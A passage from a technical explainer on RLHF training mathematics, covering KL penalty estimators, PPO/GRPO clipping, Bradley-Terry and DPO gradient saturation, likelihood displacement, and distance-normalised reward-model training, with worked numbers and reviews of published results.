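K3 has the same average as K1 because ρ_ref averages to one over the policy's samples. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is still wrong in either position. In the two-answer example, K3 in the loss gives an expected gradient of p − q, where q is the reference model's success rate. This is the cross-entropy gradient with the reference model as a soft target, so training in effect minimises the KL in the swapped direction.

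| Gradient of the penalty for z, reference at 10% | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL, and K1 in the reward | 0 | 0.55 | 0.067 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| K3 in the reward | 0 | 0.15 | −0.82 |

A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. At p = 0.99, K3 in the loss pulls about 13 times as hard as the true KL. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign there, so it pushes the policy further from the reference model, which may help explain why this version made training collapse in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

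The choice also changes where the update vanishes. If the program combines K3 in the loss with the plain expected-reward gradient, the two gradients cancel at p = 0.59 for β = 0.5 and at p = 0.91 for β = 0.1. With the true KL, they cancel at p = 0.45 and p = 0.9996, respectively. Two programs with the same stated objective and the same β can therefore produce models that behave differently.

These results assume that the answers come from the current policy. After a step or two on the same batch, none of the four versions gives the exact gradient.

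When the KL penalty is part of the loss, GRPO can update the policy even on a prompt that the model always gets wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, write the gradient of this loss as a reward term plus a separate penalty term. If all the answers in a group get the same mark, the reward term is zero, but the penalty term remains and can move the policy back towards the reference model.

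### Ratio clipping, case by case

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on each batch. The policy changes with every step, but the advantages still describe the policy that produced the answers. Clipping limits how much these outdated advantages affect the updates.

For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The objective for that token is

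min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

where A is the advantage and clip(ρ) is ρ confined to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The usual value of ε is 0.2. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, work out the gradient for each sign of the advantage.

If A is positive, the smaller product comes from the smaller ratio, so the objective equals

A × min(ρ, 1 + ε)

For a token with positive advantage, the clipped objective rises with the probability ratio ρ up to 1 + ε and is flat beyond that, so the gradient is zero only when the token's probability has already risen by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

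If A is negative, multiplying by it reverses the order, and the smaller product comes from the larger ratio. The objective equals

A × max(ρ, 1 − ε)

When the advantage is negative, the clipped objective is flat for probability ratios below 1 − ε, so its gradient is zero only when the token's probability has already fallen by more than a fraction ε of its value under the old policy.

Wherever the objective isn't flat, the gradient is

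A × ρ × ∇log π(token)

because the gradient of ρ is ρ × ∇log π(token). The table shows the multiplier A × ρ for advantages of 1 and −1, with zeros where clipping applies.

| Advantage | Change in the token's probability since sampling | ρ | Multiplier with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up by half | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | Down by half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | Down by half | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | Up by half | 1.5 | −1.5 |

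All four ratios are outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but clipping removes only two of the gradients, those where the token's probability has already moved in the direction its advantage pushes it. In the other two cases, the probability has moved the opposite way, perhaps because updates from other answers changed the same weights, so the gradient stays and can correct the move.

ρ is 1 on the first step after sampling, so clipping has no effect on that step, and a program that takes only one step per batch never clips. A single pass through the batch can still involve clipping if the program splits the batch into smaller ones and updates the weights after each.

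### What a limit of 0.2 allows

Clipping depends on how far a token's probability has moved since sampling, not on how much error is left. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient at 0.012, though its cross-entropy error would still be 0.988. A token that starts at 0.5 keeps its gradient until 0.6. Both can rise by 20%, but the absolute rise is 50 times as large for the second token. A token that starts above about 0.83 never reaches the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1.

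If each batch raised a rare token's probability by a factor of 1.2, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5, and 47 to get there from 0.0001. The token would also have to appear in a successful answer in every batch, which is the harder condition to meet for rare behaviour. Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the probability moves, though, because one large step can carry it from 0.01 to well past 0.012 before the gradient becomes zero, and updates from other tokens can keep moving it afterwards.

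The limit is also much looser for a whole answer than for a single token. If the probability of each token in a 100-token answer rises by a factor of 1.2, the answer becomes about 80 million times more likely, even though no token has gone past the limit.

DAPO raises only the upper clipping limit, which allows the probability of unlikely tokens to increase more. Other researchers have suspected that the standard limits favour behaviour that is already likely, and have used this to explain why even random rewards sometimes improve a model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this explanation is disputed.

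Whether clipping also removes the KL penalty's gradient depends on where the penalty is added. In GRPO the penalty is outside the clipped expression, so a token whose reward gradient is cut to zero at a probability of 0.012 still gets the penalty's gradient, which lowers the token's probability again if it is above the reference model's. When the penalty is part of the reward, it is included in the advantage, so clipping removes the gradients from both the reward and the penalty.

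### When a penalised token has become more likely

The multiplier in the last row of the clipping table has no upper limit. It grows in proportion to ρ when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen since sampling. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, call this a blind spot in both PPO and GRPO.

For example, suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38 under GRPO. A token in one of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.01 at sampling, and updates from other answers have since raised it to 0.05. The ratio is 5 and the multiplier is −1.9, five times its value on the first step.

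The update is "unbounded" only in the sense that no single limit covers all tokens. Each token's update has a limit because its probability can't exceed 1. The gradient for the token's own logit has size |A| × p(1 − p)/p₀, where p₀ is its probability at sampling and p is its current probability. This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals |A|/(4p₀). That maximum is half of |A| for a token sampled at probability 0.5, but 25 times |A| for one sampled at 0.01, so the rarest tokens can produce the largest corrections.

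A large correction is useful if the token was a mistake. Liu and Chen worry that it often wasn't, because GRPO penalises the sound steps in a failed answer along with the mistakes. PPO's clipping rule has the same gap, but PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, which should make large penalties on useful tokens less common.

An existing remedy, dual-clip PPO, stops the objective from falling further once ρ passes a second limit, usually 3. Liu and Chen propose a limit of 1.2 for these tokens. Both remedies make the objective flat beyond the limit, which removes the gradient instead of capping it. This protects a useful token from a huge penalty, but under the 1.2 limit, a mistaken token whose probability has risen by more than 20% gets no correction until the program samples a new batch.

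## Derivation for preference pairs: how Bradley-Terry and DPO gradients saturate

A reward model learns from labelled pairs of answers, one chosen by a person and one rejected. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the chance that a person prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one:

P = exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected)) = sigmoid(d)

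where d = r_chosen − r_rejected is the margin. This is a softmax over two logits, so d plays the same part as z in the two-answer example. The loss is −log sigmoid(d), and its gradient is

−sigmoid(−d) × (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

The weight, sigmoid(−d), is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The bracketed term takes the place of the Jacobian, and its norm can be small when the model represents the two answers similarly.

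| Margin, d | Loss | Bradley-Terry weight, sigmoid(−d) | Weight without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.0 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight saturates at both ends, approaching 0 on pairs the model confidently orders correctly and 1 on pairs it confidently orders incorrectly.

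A tied pair has a weight of 0.5, about half that of a badly misranked pair. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the correct formula but makes the common mistake of saying that the gradient is largest when the two scores are similar. The mistake may arise because near-ties do have the largest weights among pairs that the model already orders correctly.

The weight sigmoid(d) × sigmoid(−d), in the table's last column, does peak at ties. It comes from an objective that raises the preference probability itself instead of its logarithm. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) proposes such an objective and reports that it converges more slowly than DPO, which uses the Bradley-Terry weight. Expected reward and cross-entropy differ in the same way, with weights of p(1 − p) and 1 − p respectively.

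In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier RL methods for training models to reason before judging an answer lacked the Bradley-Terry weight. Those methods weighted every pair equally, so they overfitted pairs the model had already learned. Feng and colleagues' method includes the weight and did better on three benchmarks, though it also changes how training credits the reasoning.

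### Margins grow like a logarithm

If the bracket has length 1 and steps are small, the margin follows the equation that z followed under cross-entropy:

dd/dt = sigmoid(−d)

The margin takes about 6 time units to rise from −5 to 0, about 152 to rise from 0 to 5, and about 21,900 to rise from 5 to 10. Once the margin is large, it is roughly log t, so raising it by one more unit requires training for about 2.7 times as long.

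If the model can order every pair correctly, the margins keep growing indefinitely, as with hard targets in SFT, but in a training run of ordinary length their growth soon nearly stops.

This makes the final margin a poor measure of how much better one answer is. Suppose everyone prefers a clear explanation both to a slightly wordier one and to an answer with a dangerous medical error. Both pairs have the same target, a preference probability of 1, and at a margin of 5 both have a weight of 0.007. Little gradient remains to push the second margin above the first. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that Bradley-Terry describes the probability of a preference, not its extent.

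Disagreement between annotators would supply some of the missing information. If 70% of them prefer one answer, the average gradient is zero at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. But *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) reports that most datasets have a single annotator or release only the majority's choice.

A loosely determined margin can also disturb other comparisons. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three answers, where 99% of people in the data prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. One reward model learns a probability of 0.9999 for A over C, another learns 0.9801, and both learn 0.02 for C over B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that A beats B is then 0.995 in the first model (the paper prints 0.96) and 0.50 in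 the second. The margins for A over C are 9.2 and 3.9, yet the average gradient on that pair has a magnitude of 0.0099 in both models. RL uses these scores as rewards, so the difference in margins carries over into the reward spread.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a reward model orders 1,000 pairs correctly, with a margin of 5 each, but 20 of the labels are wrong. The margin for a wrongly labelled pair is then −5, which gives it a weight of 0.993, about 148 times that of a correctly labelled pair. The 20 wrongly labelled pairs have a total weight of 19.9, against 6.6 for the other 980, so 2% of the data supplies three quarters of the total weight.

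The ceiling on the gradient weight limits the damage from mislabelled pairs. A pair with a margin of −10 gets almost the same weight as one at −5, whereas under a squared loss on the margin, the weight would keep growing as the margin became more negative.

The effect on the trained model depends on whether it can distinguish the mislabelled pairs from the rest. If it can't, the gradients from the correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs balance at a margin of log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, and the noise stops the margins from growing further. If it can, it learns the wrong order for the mislabelled pairs, and under the equation above their margin takes only 6 time units to rise from −5 to 0.

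The weight without the logarithm would cut each wrong label's influence to 0.007. It would do the same to a correct label on a pair that the model has badly misjudged. Because the margin is the same in both cases, a weight that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish wrong labels from wrong predictions.

### Moving the point where the gradient vanishes

Label smoothing works here as it does in SFT. With a target of 1 − ε, the push on the margin becomes

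sigmoid(−d) − ε

which is zero at d = log[(1 − ε)/ε], or 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

Adding a margin m replaces d with d − m inside the loss, so the weight becomes sigmoid(m − d). This shifts the curve to the right by m, so the gradient fades at larger values of d but still never reaches zero.

| Push on the margin | d = −5 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
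| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.893 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.093 |
| Margin term, m = 3 | 0.9997 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming very confident, but it reduces the gradient from a mislabelled pair with a score difference of −5 by only a tenth. If annotators rate how strong each preference is, the developer can restore that information with a margin term, m, that is larger for stronger preferences. The margin also slightly increases the gradient from wrong labels, and it forces the scores too far apart if m is large where the real difference is small.

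Ties need a different change. A tied pair should have a margin near zero, but if annotators must pick a winner, it gets labelled as a full win for one answer. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that Bradley-Terry reward models often give tied pairs sizeable margins. It adds a tie as a third outcome, with a parameter k that sets how likely ties are. In the usual form of this model, the chosen answer wins outright with probability sigmoid(d − log k), so decisive pairs get a margin term of log k, while the gradient on a tied pair is zero at d = 0. With the paper's k of 5, the margin term is 1.6, and two answers with equal scores tie two thirds of the time.

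### DPO measures error from the reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, where π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the policy being trained in place of π* gives the margin

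d = β × (log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)])

The loss is again −log sigmoid(d), and the gradient is

−β × sigmoid(−d) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

The weight has the same form as before, but the error now depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on which answer the policy makes more likely. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whether the policy makes the preferred answer far more likely or far less likely than the rejected one.

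Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability ratio of the chosen answer to the rejected one is −40 under the reference model. Training raises the ratio to −10, so the margin is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the weight has fallen to 0.047. The policy still makes the rejected answer about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one, and equal probabilities would require a margin of 4. If the gradient of the log-probability ratio has constant length, moving the margin from 3 to 4 takes longer than moving it from 0 to 3.

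Chen and colleagues prove in general that, if c is the reference model's log-ratio of rejected to chosen, the policy orders the pair correctly exactly when the loss is at or below −log sigmoid(βc). In this example, the loss must fall from 0.69 at the start to 0.018. Even a perfectly optimised policy may still order the pair incorrectly. They show that its probability ratio of chosen to rejected is the reference model's ratio multiplied by the odds that people prefer the chosen answer, raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and c = 40, more than 98.2% of people must prefer the chosen answer for the optimal policy to rank it first.

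Chen and colleagues' experiments support this. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. At the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ordered wrongly, although the loss had fallen steadily. The uncorrected pairs don't necessarily mean the model is poor. The chosen answer is often longer, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each is a product of more factors, so they don't recommend using the share of correctly ordered pairs to measure model quality.

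DPO avoids RL's weak start on rare behaviour because the dataset supplies the helpful answer, as in SFT. In the two-answer example, the bracket equals 1 whatever p is, so the gradient for z is β × sigmoid(−d). For the model that refuses 9,999 times in 10,000, this gradient starts at 0.05 with β = 0.1, compared with 0.0001 under expected reward. The probability of the helpful answer reaches 50% in about 240 time units instead of about 10,000.

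*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that removing the fading weight could make the language model degenerate. This is consistent with the fact that, without the weight, nothing stops training from pushing the two answers' probabilities further apart.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 40, the loss decreases as much as if the chosen answer's had risen by 30 and the rejected answer's had stayed the same. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this drop in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

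The logit gradient alone doesn't explain it. For two single-token answers, the softmax terms in the bracket cancel, leaving 1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. If each token's logit could move independently, the chosen token's probability would rise at every step.

But the logits share weights. A language model computes each logit by multiplying a hidden vector by the token's own vector. As a toy case, suppose these vectors are single numbers, and the token's number is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the hidden number. For each unit of increase, the logit of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" falls by 2, so the margin between them grows by 1. The logit of "Yes" also rises by 1, so probability moves to the opposite answer.

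Razin and colleagues found this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", but the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Their theory predicts a larger fall when the model represents the two answers more similarly.

An older explanation, which *MaPPO* (2025) recounts, relies on the KL divergence. The average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the reference model's own answers equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the chosen answers are typical of the reference model, perhaps because SFT trained it on them, their average log-probability can't rise. This can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models that had not undergone SFT.

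Displacement does no harm if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". It did serious harm when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although nothing in the training rewarded compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar representations in the model raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers also raised it, but by less.

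### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely answer can also lower the probability of the chosen answer. They call this the squeezing effect.

Lowering a rejected token's log-probability is an SFT step on that token in reverse. Its logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. If the first of the four tokens from the SFT example, with probabilities 0.01, 0.90, 0.06 and 0.03, is the rejected one, a step of 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.0084, 0.908, 0.056 and 0.028. The top token gains about five times as much probability as the rejected token loses, and the rest of its gain comes from the two tokens that were not rejected.

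If the rejected token is instead the one with probability 0.90, its logit falls by 0.10 per unit of step size, and the other three tokens all become more likely. So pushing down a likely token spreads probability out, whereas pushing down an unlikely one concentrates it.

In DPO, the chosen answer's gradient cancels these softmax terms only where both answers have the same preceding text. After the first token that differs, the contexts differ too, so the gradient only pushes down on the rejected answer's tokens. This push grows stronger as a token's probability falls, because one minus that probability grows towards 1. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to this kind of growing error along directions where the loss curves steeply, and reduces it with an optimiser that favours flatter regions.

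DPO's shrinking weight only partly limits the gradient from easy rejected answers. A rejected answer that was already very unlikely under the reference model still starts with a weight of 0.5, because the margin measures change from that model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, finds that the weight often fails to suppress the gradient from these answers.

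To see where the probability goes, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen answer. During DPO, this sequence kept getting more likely, while the other answers, including the chosen ones, got less likely. The sequence need not be fluent, and Ren links its rise to degenerate output, such as a model that repeatedly thanks the user.

Rejected answers that the current policy generated itself cause less squeezing, since they are more likely to start with a high probability. Ren also proposes a remedy that needs less compute, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the standard pipeline's model before DPO, and 69% after both had four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 47% and 60%. The remedy is risky when the rejected answers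 are harmful, because SFT makes them more likely and DPO may not fully undo that. Ren suggests running SFT on a varied set of acceptable answers instead.

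## Reward-model experiments: ranking error against the distance between two answers

In the Bradley-Terry gradient, the ranking error, sigmoid(−d), multiplies the difference between the two answers' reward gradients, ∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients in real reward models and found that the length of this difference vector varies a lot from pair to pair, so a wrongly ranked pair can produce a weak update if the model represents its two answers similarly.

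The distance between the two answers varies widely from pair to pair. In a safety pair, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so they have little text in common. In one coding pair, the answers are programs that look for the largest prime factor of n and differ by a single letter. One program checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, while the other checks whether n itself is prime. Because n is never prime in this task, the second program always returns 1.

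### Why similar answers give small gradients

A reward model usually consists of a language model with a scoring layer on top. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h, and the scoring layer computes

r = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The constant cancels in the margin:

d = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

The derivative of d with respect to w is h_chosen − h_rejected, so the scoring layer's gradient has length

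sigmoid(−d) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

This result is exact. Xie and colleagues call the second factor the representation distance.

Nearly all the weights are in the layers below, where the result needs an assumption. The gradient there contains the difference between two Jacobians, one per answer, which record how h moves when the weights move. Xie and colleagues assume that the size of this difference is at most L times the representation distance. The whole gradient then has length at most

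sigmoid(−d) × k × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²)

The assumption is strong because it implies that if two answers have the same h, every small change in the weights moves both vectors identically. A network could compute the same vector from two different texts in different ways. An upper bound also doesn't prove that a larger distance gives a larger gradient. The scoring layer provides a lower bound, because the whole gradient can't be shorter than the part from that layer, but this bound is k times smaller than the upper one.

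Measurements are therefore more informative than the bound. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the representation distance and the full length of ∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected for gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

The distance between two answers limits how extreme the ranking error can be, because the size of the margin can't exceed the length of w times the distance. If w has length 1 and the distance is 0.1, the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the ranking error lies between 0.475 and 0.525. So the model can rank two very similar answers wrongly, but only by a small margin. A very large ranking error requires a large distance, which increases the gradient further.

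### Pairs with equal error

To isolate the effect of distance, Xie and colleagues grouped pairs of answers into bins with nearly the same ranking error. Within each bin, the gradient norm rose with distance. They conclude that distance dominates the learning signal, but a comparison that holds error nearly constant can't show whether distance or error matters more.

Feng and colleagues removed the error factor, a weight based on ranking error, from their method for training models to reason before judging an answer. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. These drops are larger than any gain Xie and colleagues got by correcting for distance, but the two methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

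Xie and colleagues also compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average and the smallest representation distances. RewardBench is a test set, so these are the gradients its pairs would produce if the model trained on them. The pattern in the training data could be different.

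### NormBT: dividing out the distance

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

where μ is a running average of the distance. After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. The program treats the weight as a constant when it differentiates the loss. Dividing by the full gradient length would be more accurate, but it would need an extra backward pass for every pair, whereas h is already available.

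The table shows how one step of gradient descent on the scoring layer alone affects two pairs with a margin of 0, using a learning rate of 0.01 and μ = 5.

| | Distance 1 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length, plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rise in margin, plain Bradley-Terry | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Gradient length, NormBT | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rise in margin, NormBT | 0.025 | 0.25 |

NormBT makes the two gradients equal in size, but the margin still rises ten times as much for the distant pair. Under the plain loss it rises a hundred times as much, because the distance affects both the length of the step and how far a step of a given length moves the margin. Making the rises equal would require dividing the plain loss's gradient by the squared distance.

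Xie and colleagues trained both base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each: a random sample of Unified-Feedback and the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference collection. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, so the updates kept the gradients' relative sizes. The table shows the change in RewardBench accuracy, in percentage points, from plain Bradley-Terry to NormBT.

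| Base model and dataset | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

On Unified-Feedback, reasoning accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% with gemma and from 71.7% to 76.9% with Llama. (The paper's printed average for the Llama baseline is higher than the mean of its four category scores, which would reduce the gain from 2.3 to 1.7.) Most of the improvement is in reasoning, as the theory predicts. When the plain and NormBT versions of gemma disagreed about a test pair, NormBT's advantage was also clearest if the distance between the two answers was small.

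A repeat of the experiment on 40,000 pairs, with five random seeds per method, gave a reasoning gain of 5.2 ± 2.1 points and an average gain of 1.5 ± 0.6. If the ±2.1 is a standard error, as one of the paper's captions suggests, the standard deviation of the reasoning gain across seeds would be nearly 5 points. We can be fairly confident that reasoning improved, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between single runs is weak evidence.

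### What the alternatives suggest about the cause

Xie and colleagues tested several other changes to the loss or the training procedure. These are the scores for gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback.

| Method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Margin term inside the loss | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Loss multiplied by the rating difference | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 70.0 |
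| Gradient clipping | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Layer normalisation before scoring | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| Batch-wise reward regularisation | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity | 75.4 | 71.9 |

Reasoning accuracy fell with the margin term, which uses the difference between the two answers' ratings to change the error factor. This fits the view that the error factor wasn't the problem, although noisy ratings could also explain the drop. Multiplying the whole loss by the rating difference raised reasoning accuracy by 2.7 points with Gemma but only 1.1 with Llama.

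Xie and colleagues say label smoothing hurts because it further weakens gradients that are already weak when the distance between two answers is small. The arithmetic doesn't support this explanation. Subtracting 0.1 from every ranking error removes about a fifth of the gradient for a close pair, whose error is near 0.5, but more than four fifths for a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 2. Label smoothing therefore increases close pairs' share of the gradient. With Llama it even raised reasoning accuracy slightly, from 71.7% to 72.5%. Adding NormBT to label smoothing brought gemma to 81.0%, so the reweighting more than made up for whatever harm label smoothing did.

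Gradient clipping shrinks a batch's gradient when it is too long. It doesn't change the relative weights of the pairs in the batch, yet it produced about half as large a reasoning gain as NormBT. Some of NormBT's benefit may therefore come from avoiding occasional very large steps. Layer normalisation, which standardises each vector h before scoring, didn't help reasoning. It controls the overall scale but leaves some pairs much closer together than others.

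Removing the running average lowers reasoning accuracy to 65.0%, ten points below the accuracy with the plain loss, even though pairs in the same batch keep the same relative weights. Representation distances shift substantially during training, so dividing by them without multiplying by a running average changes the overall step size. The overall step size can therefore matter more than how the update is divided among pairs. The cosine similarity result is better evidence for the distance explanation. The reasoning gain disappears when the angle between the two vectors replaces the distance that appears in the scoring layer's gradient.

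### From rankings to useful rewards

Reward models are meant to improve another model's answers, which a ranking benchmark tests only indirectly. Xie and colleagues tested this more directly with best-of-n selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. They used 1,000 prompts with up to 402 answers each, and scored the chosen answers with a larger reward model. The answers NormBT chose scored higher than those chosen by any baseline. However, the larger model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so it may share biases with the models it was used to evaluate.

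On three further benchmarks, NormBT's average gains were 1.1 points on RM-Bench, 4.1 on RewardBench 2 and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). According to Xie and colleagues, PPE corresponds better to a language model's performance after RLHF, and NormBT reached only 51.3% on it. They didn't use the reward models in a full RL run, and both base models are small. The results support the claim that distance affects what a reward model learns, but they don't show that correcting for it produces a better assistant.

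Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) has had such a test. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from a closely related problem. They argue that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the hidden vectors h too uneven, which leads to extreme scores and poor generalisation. BSR penalises batches whose scores don't sum to zero. Scores of 10 and −10 do sum to zero, so the penalty doesn't directly limit the margin of a pair. Unlike NormBT, BSR doesn't reweight pairs by distance.

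Hong and colleagues applied BSR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on the Skywork data. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, which have subtle differences, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at about 70%. NormBT had a similar but smaller effect on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% on hard pairs and fell from 84.6% to 83.8% on easy ones. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that hard-pair accuracy is the best predictor of the resulting policy's quality, and that easy-pair accuracy barely predicts it.

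They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RLOO, using each reward model in turn. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, as judged by GPT-4, was 2.6% before RL, 8.4% with the plain reward model and 9.0% with BSR. The paper's "7%" gain is the relative difference between the last two figures. The difference in answer length was clearer, with an average of 1,337 for BSR and 2,180 for the plain reward model. In a separate RLOO comparison, scores from a reference reward model stopped improving halfway through training with the plain reward model but kept rising with BSR.

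BSR slightly lowered reasoning accuracy in Xie and colleagues' test, which used a smaller model, different data and a different benchmark. The two papers therefore don't show which method is better.

### Noisy and overconfident pairs

A small representation distance can mean that one answer contains a subtle but decisive mistake, or that the answers are near-duplicates and the label is almost arbitrary. NormBT increases the weight of both kinds of pair. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and acknowledged that noisier data could need more care.

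Methods for noisy labels often do the opposite and give less weight to pairs that the model finds difficult. *FocalPO* (2025) multiplies the DPO loss by P^γ, where P is the model's probability for the labelled order and γ is a positive constant. If the program differentiates this factor too, the push on the margin becomes

P^γ × (1 − P) × (1 + γ log P)

This is negative when P is below exp(−1/γ). With γ = 1, training would push any pair with P below 0.37 further towards the wrong order. With γ = 0.1, this happens only to pairs with P below about 0.00005.

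A gentler approach builds the chance of a wrong label into the likelihood. One of the baselines in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the loss

−log[(1 − ε) sigmoid(d) + ε sigmoid(−d)]

where ε is the share of flipped labels. With ε = 0.02, the push on the margin peaks at about 0.75 near d = −2, then falls to 0.24 at d = −5 and 0.002 at d = −10. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 20 wrong labels, the wrong labels' share of the total weight falls from three quarters to about 43%. Correct labels on badly misjudged pairs lose influence too.

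Other methods estimate the reliability of each pair separately. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single ε with a flipping probability that depends on the pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* lowers the weight of suspect pairs or reverses their labels. In its simulation, the relative error was 0.381, against 0.385 for the baseline with one ε, so estimating reliability pair by pair added little there. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to fragile pairs, whose margins would shrink sharply if the model changed slightly. It reports better accuracy than methods designed for noise when labels are deliberately flipped, and finds that fragile pairs include a disproportionate share of wrong labels.

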